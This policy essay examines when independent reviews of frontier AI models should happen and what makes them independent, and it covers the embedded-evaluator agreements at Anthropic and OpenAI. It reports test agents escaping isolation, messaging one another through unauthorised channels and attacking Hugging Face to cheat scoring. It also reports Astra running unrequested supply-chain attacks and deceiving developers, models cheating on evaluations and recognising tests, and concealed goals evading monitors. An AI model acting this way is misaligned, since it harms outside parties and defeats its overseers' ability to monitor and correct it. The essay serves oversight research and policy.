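Actual use is the hardest item to fill in, because someone with access to a model may still be unable to use it for a particular job. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, investigated an attack on its systems in July 2026, it first tried commercial hosted models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack data. The company finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines.

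The proposal lacks two dates needed to measure the gap. It has no separate date for internal deployment, although the table can record this under actual use, and no date for the end of an independent review. If both were added, anyone could calculate the gap at each stage for models whose developers disclosed the dates. Developers would have to supply most of this information, since outsiders cannot see when staff first used a model.

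### The argument that public release is the wrong line

Some evaluators think that arguments about previews and general availability miss the main danger, which arises earlier. Their case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model can cause serious harm during training or internal use.
2. This has already happened.
3. Tests of the final checkpoint come too late to prevent it.
4. Public release is therefore the wrong line at which to require a review.

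METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made an early version of this case, criticising rules that treat a model as completely safe until the developer deploys it. It called for earlier tests of dangerous capabilities and better security throughout development. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, put the case more strongly in a July 2026 post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). He wrote that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a smart misaligned model would cause harm during training or internal tests.

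A model can cause harm before release. Developers let models write and run code during training, and give them tools and sometimes network access. They isolate the computers used for this, but the isolation may fail. Until 2026, people could reasonably doubt that a failure would matter much outside the company.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. Agents, which are copies of a model that pursue a task over many steps, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

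| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for others through an unauthorised channel |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but does not recognise the wider problem |
| 8 July | Agents in the resumed tests begin communicating again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
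| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack without any human telling them to. Many had been trying to solve tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they appear to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat.

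Wijk and colleagues, who work for METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's systems or the company's response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The evidence about May and June therefore comes mostly from OpenAI. Still, the company was reporting its own failures, and the outside investigation supports the central claim that agents under test attacked another company.

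The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data, but they did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. The incident shows that a model can harm outsiders before release, although the damage in this case was limited.

Any rule tied to public release would not have applied to the main model, because it was never going to be released. Even a rule that required review before internal deployment might not have applied, because OpenAI was still testing the model to learn what it could do. Requiring review earlier would help only if the rule also covered the conditions under which developers and reviewers run their tests.

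### Would earlier tests have caught it?

OpenAI later examined a training run that contributed to the internal model. It found that, as the run went on, agents more often probed systems they were not supposed to touch and communicated with one another without permission. Reviewers with access to the training records could have seen these trends weeks before the attack. But OpenAI found them with monitoring methods it had improved after the incident, so reviewers in May might have had more trouble recognising them.

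An OpenAI team saw some of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the July security incident did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings. An outside reviewer could have made the warnings harder to ignore, but only if the findings reached someone able to stop the tests.

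Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives another reason to begin reviews earlier. A model might show signs of hidden goals at one point in training but learn to conceal them by the end. Apollo argues that the model would escape detection only if it were careful about when to misbehave and humans could not follow its reasoning. In that case, reviewers could miss the problem in the final checkpoint but find it in an earlier one. Apollo proposes that outsiders test intermediate checkpoints, inspect training data and examine how the developer responded to warning signs.

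The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence for this worry. The agents discussed their actions openly in their recorded reasoning. OpenAI was not running its monitors on the tests at the time, but it found them effective at flagging the activity when it later ran them on the records. Apollo also says it is very uncertain whether concealed goals are much easier to find during training, and it hopes to offer these assessments itself. The incident supports the simpler point that a test after training cannot prevent harm that has already occurred.

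Apollo expects that reviews during training would not slow a model's release, whereas tests of a near-final model can delay it. These reviews would require access to some of a company's most sensitive information, though, and evaluators have little experience using it.

The AI Security Institute suggests testing a model at several points rather than choosing one. Reviewers would test again when a model surpassed the previous best during training or deployment, when its developer made a major change to it after release, or when outside research made it more capable. Under this approach, a hosted model might need another review if its developer gave it new tools months after launch, even though few people would call that a new release.

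### Why public release still matters

Review before public release still matters, although the premises show that it is not enough. In a 2025 article, METR agrees that testing before deployment can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by outsiders and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. METR calls such testing probably necessary, though insufficient.

Public release multiplies the number of users and the chances of deliberate misuse. Someone who wants to attack a hospital's computers can use Mythos Preview only if a partner lets them in or they find an unauthorised route. They could use a generally available model by opening an account, if its safeguards failed. In Commey's model of release, well-funded attackers may be able to steal or buy a comparable model anyway, whereas opportunistic attackers often have no alternative and gain most from public access.

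The protections around a model also change between stages. OpenAI retested its models after the incident and found that the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the same kind of test. The internal tests had run without these protections. Based on OpenAI's own experiments, a hosted public product may be much less likely to attack someone on its own initiative than the same model inside the company, though the danger from malicious users grows once the model is public.

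Publishing a model's weights can create both dangers at once. The downloaded file does not include the developer's monitoring and account controls, and a user may run the model without replacing them. OpenAI could isolate the internal model in the July incident once it understood what had happened, but a published model stays available to anyone who has a copy. The case for finishing a review before giving access is therefore strongest when the weights will be published, but the review should start much earlier because of the danger of uncontrolled behaviour.

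### What each line of review can address

| Review takes place | Main risks it can address | What it comes too late to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Escapes from test environments, growing misbehaviour, and dangerous models that will never be released | Harm from earlier checkpoints |
| Before internal deployment | Damage by a model doing the company's own work | Harm during training |
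| Before a limited preview | Misuse or leaks involving partners and their suppliers | Harm during internal use |
| Before general availability | Misuse by ordinary customers, and weak safeguards | Harm by partners, or by people who gained access through them |
| Before publication of weights | Misuse after users remove the safeguards, and uncontrolled use that nobody can switch off | Harm from the hosted version |

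Reviewers cannot do all this work at the start, because developers keep changing a model and its safeguards until shortly before launch. For example, reviewers in May could have looked for the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack, but they could not have established whether the safeguards on a product planned for September would resist misuse.

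## What a review before release is meant to achieve

Independent testing may delay a release, so its purpose matters. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, says the aims of such testing are to confirm safety claims, make the methods more independent and add expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise treats outside evaluation as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. Governments and critics often also want reviewers to find dangers that the company never mentioned, warn likely victims, and record why the company went ahead with the release.

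Together these aims give five purposes, and a late review damages some of them more than others.

| Purpose | Evidence it needs | What failure looks like | If the review ends after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find dangers the developer missed | Tests that reviewers design themselves, including some with safeguards off | Reviewers repeat the developer's tests, or readers take a brief search that found nothing as proof of safety | Weakened, and lost if the harm comes first |
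| Check the developer's claims | The same checkpoint, the methods and the raw results | Reviewers endorse a result they could not verify | Mostly unharmed, though early customers relied on unchecked claims |
| Test whether safeguards match capabilities | Results with safeguards on and off | Safeguards suit a weaker model than the one on sale | Weakened for hosted models, lost for open weights |
| Give defenders time to prepare | What the model can attack, at what cost, and what stops it | The warning is too vague, or attackers get the model first | Lost for the time that has passed |
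| Produce a decision for which someone can be held to account | The findings, a standard set in advance, and the reasons of a named decision-maker | Nobody can tell whether the findings mattered | Lost for the decision to release, though not for later decisions to keep selling |

### Finding dangers the developer missed

OpenAI's own tests suggested that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting limits. In one test, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden target nearby. With production safeguards off, Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.

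The UK's AI Security Institute designed a different test and got the opposite ranking. It gave the models difficult cybersecurity challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in an environment where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of every command, so no real systems were at risk. The institute wanted to see whether a model would attack outside software projects to solve its challenge. One way to do this is a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that other people use.

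Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

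Both sets of results can be right, because a model that leaves one kind of forbidden target alone may still attack another. OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face incident, while the institute based its test on cases where models had attacked real open-source projects. This is a good argument for letting reviewers design their own tests, since a developer tends to look for the failures it already knows about.

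The ranking is more certain than the exact rate. OpenAI's system card reports the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The institute later published a rate of 29.2%, which may come from its follow-up experiments or from a different way of counting, so it is safest to compare it only with the older models' rates in the same publication. The card also reports that Astra misbehaved in only 2 of 500 runs when the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly. Customers can apply this now by telling the model what is off limits.

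### What the test implies for the public version

The institute ran its test with Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI built to detect and block attacks, turned off. The 29.2% therefore describes the model's behavior in a provocative situation without these filters, and doesn't estimate how often the public version would complete such an attack.

In the same situation, the public version's attack rate would be roughly the rate without classifiers multiplied by the share of attacks the classifiers miss. Astra would complete an attack in about 2.9% of runs if they missed one attack in ten, and in about 0.3% if they missed one in a hundred. Both shares are hypothetical, and the real one cannot be determined from the institute's result. According to Help Net Security, the institute said that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block this behaviour, but that isolation and monitoring may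 also be necessary. It added that these could become less reliable as models get better at escaping.

The result probably applies more directly to anyone who uses Astra with fewer filters, such as researchers testing its most advanced cyber features. It also shows how much of the public version's safety may depend on the classifiers, which is a reason to have outsiders test them.

### Checking claims and safeguards

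Outsiders can check some claims from public documents, but Brundage and colleagues argue that these documents rarely show whether the company softened or withheld bad results. A company can also mislead readers through what it emphasises. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, criticised OpenAI's launch announcement for presenting Astra as far better behaved while leaving out independent findings that pointed the other way. OpenAI had included those findings in the system card, so the complaint is that it did not give them enough prominence.

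This kind of check keeps most of its value after release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 8 July, 22 days after the Chinese company Z.ai released the model with open weights. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and that its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. A government could still use these comparisons to judge how far Chinese models were behind American ones. CAISI also found that the model performed unevenly on safeguards and security, but by then Z.ai could no longer change the copies people had downloaded.

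To judge whether safeguards are strong enough, reviewers need to know both what the model can do without them and how often they fail. On the first question, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. On the second, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to jailbreak it for cyber purposes, compared with 59% for Sol, according to SecurityWeek.

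That is a large improvement, but the remaining 8.5% matters more for a model at the Critical level than for one that can only write clumsy phishing emails. Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made five would succeed at least once about 36% of the time (1 − 0.915⁵). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's other safeguards may catch a persistent attacker, so the true figure could be much lower. Outside testers would have to attack the whole system to measure it.

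The UK institute has done this kind of testing for several years. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way. However, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way round a model's safety rules) had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

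The AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but that it might not last after users fine-tuned the models.

### Giving defenders time to prepare

On 1 December 2026, the institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

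Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats: the models' safeguards were off, no human security team was defending the network, and the institute had disabled some of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. A set-up error also let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but called it a significant step up.

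The NCSC then gave organisations advice that included fixing flaws within hours rather than days, disconnecting old systems that nobody can patch, and practising for an attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. By then, customers had been using GPT-6 Astra since September and GPT-6.2 Astra for two weeks. OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version of the newer model and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. But anyone able to get round those safeguards had access to the model before most defenders could read the warning.

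Defenders do not always need a finished review. The NCSC acknowledged that its advice was not new, so organisations could have followed it in August, when OpenAI told the public and the security community that Astra might be Critical. A detailed review helps more when it shows defenders where to focus. For example, Irregular found that Astra scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as Sol's 51%. This suggests that improving intruder detection may still be worthwhile, even though Astra is much better than Sol at breaking in.

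### Do companies act on the findings?

Outsiders can hold a company to account for a release only if they know what its leaders had learned, what standard they applied and why they went ahead. The standard is often unclear because safety frameworks contain vague commitments, as Stelling and colleagues found.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by a research centre at Harvard, looked for public evidence of what happens to outsiders' findings. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. From these they identified 1,120 distinct findings, then narrowed them down:

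- They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks.
- They counted 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk.
- For 154 of those 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a specific measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Only 25 findings met this standard. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

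Because the definition is strict, companies may have ignored far fewer than 86% of the findings. Astra, though released after the study period, shows how a relevant measure could go uncounted. OpenAI launched the model with a new system for monitoring misaligned behaviour, which might catch attacks of the kind the UK institute had provoked. But OpenAI attributes the system to its own experience of using Astra internally, so under the Belfer Center's rules it would not count as a response to the institute.

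The study may also miss the reviews that work best. If reviewers report a problem privately and the developer fixes it before release, there may be no public record of it. OpenAI says outside testers helped it find and fix jailbreaks before it released Astra, but does not say how much they contributed. The 86% is therefore weak evidence that outside review fails to make models safer, and stronger evidence that the public cannot hold companies to account for their responses, since outsiders cannot tell a private fix from no fix.

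### Results that depend on how reviewers score cheating

Even a review that finishes on time may not produce a clear answer. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

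Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
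| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model works within the rules, whereas counting it as success comes closer to measuring what it can do by any means. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why that interval is so wide. METR considered none of the three numbers robust.

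METR still concluded that Sol was below the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it is a weaker check on OpenAI's claims because it relies partly on evidence from OpenAI.

Cheating is a wider problem, as the AI Security Institute found it in all of its own cyber capability evaluations. The institute has also shown that models score differently when they are allowed more computing power. A low score can therefore mean that the testers set too small a computing budget, and even a successful test may understate what a model could do with a larger one.

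### Models that recognise tests

Apollo Research had doubts about its Astra results partly because the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. It did so in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. OpenAI tried to make a more realistic test by replaying tasks from its own staff's coding work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations, which came from several models.

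Reviewers cannot easily correct for this, because they may not know which way it changes the results. Apollo worried that it had made Astra behave better, but in the UK institute's simulation Astra may have behaved worse because it thought its victims were not real. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised the simulation, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their limits, so a model that attacks only targets it believes are fake could still attack a real one.

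METR found Sol's bad behaviour fairly obvious, and took some reassurance from OpenAI's ability to detect and report it. But if the next models show much less bad behaviour, they could be better aligned or could have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that reviewers can't tell which from a traditional evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

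### Learning from wide use

These limits support an argument for releasing a model and learning from what happens. Customers give it tasks that no tester thought of, in real systems, for months. They also use it often enough for rare failures to appear. In OpenAI's replay of staff coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misaligned behaviour by Astra in 34 of 54,218 runs, or about 1 in 1,600. At that rate, a reviewer who ran 500 similar tasks would have a 73% chance of seeing no such case. Customers who ran a million a day would produce about 630 cases daily.

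Developers already learn from use in this way. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from difficult conversations with real users. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate review finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system. If developers learn more from use than from testing, and review findings soon go out of date, delaying a release for review may seem a poor use of time.

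The reply is that this holds only where the harm is small or reversible. The expected harm while a developer learns is roughly p × n × h, where p is the chance of failure per use, n is the number of uses before the developer fixes the problem, and h is the harm per failure. Wide use helps the developer discover a problem sooner, but it also makes n grow quickly. If a model exaggerates how much of a coding job it has finished, h is usually small and the customer can check the work. If a model helps someone disable a hospital or make a biological weapon, a single case may be unacceptable. With open weights, n has no clear upper limit because the developer cannot deliver a fix to every copy.

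Wide use also reveals less about deliberate misuse than about accidents. Customers complain when a model deletes their files, but a criminal who gets useful help from it has good reason not to report it. Developers can search their records of a hosted model's use for misuse, but they will find only what their monitoring can detect. They are therefore likely to learn least from use about some of the harms that most need review before release.

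Developers may not know in advance whether any harm from a new capability will be reversible. Capability thresholds offer a rough guide. Wide release is a good way to learn about a slightly better writing assistant, but a poor way to learn about a model that has reached a threshold. Developers can also learn from a small group of users first, which limits how many people are exposed, although internal use has its own dangers.

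Lessons from incidents can improve the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute built its supply-chain test from real attacks by AI models, and it had seen unauthorised behaviour of this kind itself. It disclosed that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations while it was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. Reviewers can now check later models for the same behaviour before release, but the institute says it still has no dependable way to spot failures that no earlier model has shown.

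## What makes a review independent

Outside reviewers can serve these purposes only if the company cannot steer them. Anyone can check whether a developer employs its reviewers. Control is harder to spot, because a company can write it into the terms of a review and never ask anyone to change a conclusion. Six questions bring most of it to light:

- Who chooses the reviewer? A company with a free choice may pick an undemanding reviewer, or drop one that embarrassed it last time.
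- Who pays? A reviewer that needs the next contract has a reason to be gentle.
- What may the reviewer see? Someone who can only send prompts to a finished model must take the company's word for how it trained and monitored the model.
- Whom may the reviewer question? Employees know which tests went badly and which records are worth reading.
- Who controls publication? A company may be able to delay a report, cut parts of it or forbid it.
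- What happens to staff who speak to the reviewer? They will say little if they think it could cost them their jobs.

A company usually also decides whether to have a reviewer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three safety frameworks, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI commits to it "when available and feasible".

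Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so Apollo Research (2026) wants reviewers to have "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

### A review that fell short on publication

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research piloted a review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site but gave them internal code, documentation and access to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. METR accepts no fees for its evaluations, so the review did fairly well on payment as well as access.

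The review by METR and Redwood was weak on independence in what it could publish. The reviewers had agreed to publish only a broad summary, OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so the public has to rely on the company's claim.

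OpenAI had a good security reason to withhold details, but the reviewers could have told readers, without describing any flaw, whether the redactions affected their conclusions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out five conditions for making such evaluations credible:

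1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns or governs them or has other significant business with them, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
2. Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without going through its managers. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
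4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. They have some protection from lawsuits, and funding that would survive a bad report.
5. Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk candidly to relevant staff one to one. The only exceptions protect sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

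Under the third and fifth conditions, a company may withhold its intellectual property from the published report but not from the evaluators. The evaluators' access matters because some of the most commercially sensitive facts about a model, such as how the company trained it, also help them judge its risks.

The letter leaves two of the six questions partly open. Companies still choose their evaluators, although the ban on other significant business narrows the choice. The protection against retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. Some signatories work at METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which developers may hire or host, so evaluators helped write the terms for their own work. Many other signatories are academics, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

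### Four levels of assurance

A reviewer can be completely independent and still know very little about a company. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence each audit justifies.

| Level | Status in January 2026 | What auditors can establish | What they cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Whether the company's information is complete, or how risky its other work is |
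| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading developers | Risks across the company, with less reliance on its own statements | That the company has not seriously deceived them |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Risks across the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | That the company has not seriously deceived them |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | That the company has not deceived them about anything significant | That the findings will still hold after the company changes its systems |

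Suppose a developer tells its auditors that it has had no serious incidents during internal use. At AAL-1, the auditors may have to accept this. At AAL-2, they could check it against internal records and interviews, but a determined company might still hide an incident. Only AAL-4 would let them rule out a significant deception. The technology and organisation needed for that did not exist when Brundage and colleagues proposed the levels.

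Brundage and colleagues also go further than the forum's letter on who chooses auditors and who pays them. They want auditors to disclose all financial relationships, and they want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People who move between auditing and the industry, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period.

### Recommendations for reviewers inside the company

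The forum's letter sets out terms for embedded evaluators, but says less about what they should do once they arrive. Charnock and colleagues recommend that they start with three subjects:

- Monitoring of internal agents: whether the monitors cover the actions that matter and reliably flag harmful ones, and whether anyone responds to the flags.
- Controls on internal agents: what restrictions the company places on them, and whether they can get round these.
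- Alignment: whether models show behaviour such as deception at any stage of their development or use, and whether current training methods will still work on more capable models.

The first two subjects include the failures behind the Hugging Face attack. All three are hard to assess from outside the company.

Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators get the same access as employees who assess similar risks, and that the company explain any refusal. Evaluators would work continuously and carry out extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. If a company cannot yet manage that, periodic reviews would be acceptable as a temporary measure.

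Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. It would cover their findings and evidence, the limits of their work, and any recommendations the company had not yet addressed. The company would see the report first and could redact narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluators would then state whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

Evaluators would first take serious concerns to a named senior employee, who would be accountable for the company's response. If that failed, they would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matured, they would take the worst unresolved problems to a government body. The company would also publish which recommendations it accepted and report on its progress. Outsiders could then tell whether it had fixed a problem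 privately or hadn't fixed it, which would address the difficulty the Belfer Center ran into.

These recommendations are strongest on internal use. They do not cover, for example, whether a new model helps novices make biological weapons, though Charnock and colleagues want later assessments to go further. Quarterly reports may also come too late for a release. If a developer launched a model a week after one report, the public might wait almost three months for the next. Embedded evaluators can solve this problem only if they also finish assessing the new model before customers get it.

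### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, and the research labs Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with OpenAI's terms for Apollo, the most detailed of its four agreements. Anthropic's terms come mainly from its announcement, which Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes. OpenAI's terms come from Apollo's announcement, which the newsletter thezvi quotes and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* summarises.

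| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Material relevant to four agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that is technically infeasible to share, or that raises security or intellectual property concerns |
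| Conversations | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the staff, and Apollo may suggest candidates |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say publicly whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

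METR has the stronger terms in almost every row, but its arrangement with Anthropic still falls short of the forum's fifth condition because METR may not see the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic tries to share architectural details after an internal check when the need is great enough. The six evaluators must also keep their work secret from METR colleagues, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

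Anthropic gives these rights only to METR so far. SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and still needs the company's approval to publish. According to Reuters, SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights afterwards. Because Anthropic can currently block publication of the findings, this review does not meet the test of independence.

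Even a company without a veto can redact a lot from a review. On 5 November, METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

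Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In his full statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also says this project began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it, so it only suggests how Anthropic may use its rights under that arrangement. METR could still publish an uncomfortable headline finding, but readers must trust METR for much of the evidence.

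Apollo's four claims all concern subversion, meaning a model secretly working against its developer's intentions. Apollo will assess whether training encouraged this, whether demanding tests can provoke it, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. It plans to publish two reports that include a list of questions it could not assess.

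Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a manager stopped a test early after bad results, and no written record exists. OpenAI could decline to confirm this, and Apollo could report the refusal but not the engineer's account. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish evidence that exists only in people's memories.

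OpenAI's other three agreements are narrower or less definite:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward. Within that run and the agreed access, it sets its own priorities. METR and OpenAI have not yet agreed the scope of a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include how test results affect release decisions.
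- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

### Altman's pledge and the signed terms

In September, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The agreements give considerable access by past standards. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other things, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies.

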